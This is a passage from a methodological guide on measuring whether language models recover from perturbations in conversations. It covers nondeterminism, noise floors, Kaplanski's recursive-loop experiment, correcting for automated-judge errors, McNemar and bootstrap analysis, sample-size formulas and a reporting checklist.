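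Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can use such a method, but they still need to report the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy at temperature 0 varied with the batch size and the type and number of processors. The paper recommends 32-bit precision, which reduces rounding errors. Users of a commercial model usually can't control the hardware, batch size or precision, and some models, such as GPT-5, offer no temperature setting (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

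Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a model whose chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At temperature 1, the model averages 67%. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer and scores 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A test should use the temperature that will be used in practice and measure how much the scores still vary.

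### Measuring the noise floor

The size of the noise floor depends on what the tester compares. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared the full text of replies at temperature 0. For GPT-4o-mini, the number of different replies was about 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when the researchers altered it. Without the 24% baseline, a reader might attribute all the variety in the replies to the altered prompts.

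Repeated runs can produce different answers, not just differences in wording that may not matter. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) had four models find the faulty lines in programs, 13 times each at temperature 0. The answer varied in 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs. A case counted if even one of the 13 answers differed, so two runs would disagree less often than these figures suggest.

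For right and wrong answers, the noise floor is the chance that two runs of the same prompt receive different marks. If a model answers an item correctly in a share p of runs, then

noise floor for the item = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The noise floor of a recovery test is the rate at which two runs of the same item differ, averaged over all items. To estimate it, the tester runs each item several times and finds the share of pairs in which one run is right and the other is wrong. If an item gets four right answers and one wrong one, four of the ten possible pairs differ, so the estimate for that item is 40%. An item that is always right has a rate of 0%, and one that is right half the time has a rate of 50%.

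A noise floor of 8% means that about 4% of items will appear lost and another 4% gained even if the perturbation does nothing. The floor may also differ between versions. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical noise hardly changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. A perturbation that leaves a model less certain could therefore make its answers noisier, so the tester should measure the floor separately for each version.

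### Separating chance from lasting change

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, shows how much the noise floor can change a conclusion. He had GPT-4o-mini continue each starting text for 30 steps at temperature 0.8, adding each output to the input for the next step. He made two undisturbed runs per text and a third in which he inserted a passage from another run partway through, then sorted the results into 12 groups of similar texts.

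He used four measures:

- Raw switching is the share of perturbed runs that end in a different group from the first undisturbed run.
- The noise floor is the share of undisturbed pairs that end in different groups.
- Net switching is raw switching minus the noise floor.
- Persistent escape is the share of runs that change group at the insertion and are in that same new group at the end.

The noise floor was 34.7%. The table shows the other measures for four lengths of insertion, with 200 runs each.

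| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Persistent escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Of the 200 runs, 69 changed group when the 400 tokens were inserted. Of these, 32 ended in the new group, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended in another group. Raw switching alone could overstate the effect by suggesting that the insertion redirects two thirds of runs.

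Net switching may understate the effect because it can't exceed 65.3 points, even if every perturbed run ends in a different group from its undisturbed partner. If the insertion redirected half the runs and the other half disagreed with their partners at the usual rate of 34.7%, raw switching would be about 67%, as observed. The net figure of 32.3 points is therefore compatible with an effect on about half the runs.

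The measured rate of persistent escape depended on how Kaplanski grouped the texts. At 400 tokens, it was 16% with 12 groups, 10% with four, and 39.5% with another grouping method. The table also gives no separate noise floor for persistent escape, although an undisturbed run could change group at the same step and stay there.

A recovery test should report any limit on the history, since a model may seem to recover only because the application has deleted the perturbation. One loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted passage dropped out after 10 to 15 steps. With the full history and insertions of about 1,500 tokens, 75% to 80% of runs moved to a different group and finished outside their original one.

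A tester can apply the same design to chat by running every clean prompt twice, comparing the two scores, and checking the perturbed conversation both right after the perturbation and at the end. The percentages don't apply to chat, because they come from a model continuing its own text, with no user and no right answer.

### Scoring without knowing the version

If the right reply is a number or a particular train, a short program can score it. For open-ended replies, the scorer should see the task as it now stands, the criteria and the final reply. The replies should be in random order, without labels showing which version each came from. Some replies will still reveal their version, for example by thanking the user for a correction.

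An automated judge's ratings need to be checked against human ratings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale for overall performance and 55% for human-likeness. Using two judges from different developers can reveal unclear cases, but if both share a bias like this, they may agree on a wrong rating.

People should therefore label a random sample of replies from every version. The tester can then estimate two error rates for the judge: how often it flags a reply that people would not flag (false alarms), and how often it fails to flag one that they would (misses). These allow a correction:

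true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

For the judge in the previous section, which has an error rate of 12% in both directions, the formula corrects the measured 16% to the true 5%. The correction should use separate error rates for each version, because a judge that scores clean replies accurately may make more errors on long, hesitant replies to contradictory requests.

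### Analysing the results by item

Miller recommends comparing two models question by question to remove the effect of some questions being hard for both. The formulas for this comparison also work for one model on two versions of a test.

When each item has one mark per version, the standard choice is the McNemar test. It excludes items whose mark stayed the same and compares the number of losses with the number of gains. If the perturbation had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

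In the second section's invented test of 100 questions, the model lost 26 items under the perturbation and gained six. In 32 coin tosses, a split at least this uneven has a probability of about 0.0005, so chance is a poor explanation. After the repair, 14 items were still lost compared with the clean run and six were gained, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.12).

As with DBPA, a non-significant result does not prove recovery. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining loss runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the data are compatible with both full recovery and almost no recovery. To claim recovery, a tester should set a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, and require the whole interval to fall below it. Shnaidman set tolerances but applied them only to the averages, not to the intervals.

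The paired bootstrap gives intervals for more complicated measures. A computer draws 100 items at random from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the marks of an item together, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for ratios such as aggregate recovery. In the invented test, aggregate recovery was 60% (interval roughly 35% to 100%) and item-level recovery was 46% (roughly 27% to 65%).

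When a test runs each item several times or in several wordings, the marks for the same item tend to be similar, so ten replies to one question give less information than one reply to each of ten questions. Treating the marks as independent makes the result look too precise. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. With repeated runs, the tester can average each item's marks within each version and then bootstrap whole items. The ordinary McNemar test does not apply to the pooled marks because they are not independent.

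### How many items are enough?

The number of items depends on how many marks are likely to change. Let L be the share of items lost and G the share gained. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the McNemar test needs about

n = (1.96 × √(L + G) + 0.84 × √(L + G − (L − G)²))² ÷ (L − G)²

If 12% of items are lost (L) and 4% are gained (G), then L + G is 0.16 and L − G is 0.08, and the formula gives 194 items. Miller's general formula gives 189 because it uses a slightly different estimate of the noise.

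Accuracy falls by the same 8 points if 16% of items change from correct to incorrect and 8% change from incorrect to correct, but the test then needs 292 items. A pilot run can provide estimates of both shares.

Repeating each item reduces the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that 198 questions could detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. This example assumes much noisier answers than the one with 194 items, so a similar number of questions can detect only larger differences.

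A test large enough to detect a loss may be too small to measure recovery. With 194 items and a loss rate of 12%, only about 23 lost items are available for measuring item-level recovery, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 96 lost items, or 800 items in total. A claim of full recovery also needs a larger test. If the repair works and 10% of marks change by chance, about 314 items give an 80% chance of showing that any remaining loss is below 5 points.

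### A reporting checklist

Commercial models can change while their name stays the same. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Published transcripts let others recalculate a test's results without running the model again, even if it has changed or disappeared. Kaplanski published all his generated texts, along with his code and settings.

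| Part of the test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Items | Source, number and identifiers; any exclusions and the reasons for them |
| Right replies | The criteria for each version, with the date on which the tester fixed them |
| Perturbation | Exact wording, position and number of repetitions; who checked it and how many examples failed |
| Repair | Exact wording, and which earlier turns remain in the history |
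| Neutral control | Exact wording, and its length compared with the perturbation |
| Conversation | Replayed, live or branching; any limit on the history or automatic summary |
| User | Script, or the simulator's model, version and instructions; results of the comparison with people |
| Model | Full version name, dates of the runs, system message, tools and reasoning setting |
| Computation | Temperature, length limit and number of runs; for local models also hardware, software, batch size and precision |
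| Scoring | Program or judge, with its version and instructions; error rates against human labels in each version |
| Noise floor | Disagreement between identical runs, separately for each version |
| Results | Items lost, gained and regained; intervals that keep each item's marks together; number of fallback responses |
| Plan | Sample-size calculation, main measure and tolerance for recovery, all fixed before the first run |
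| Files | Prompts, complete transcripts, individual marks and analysis code |
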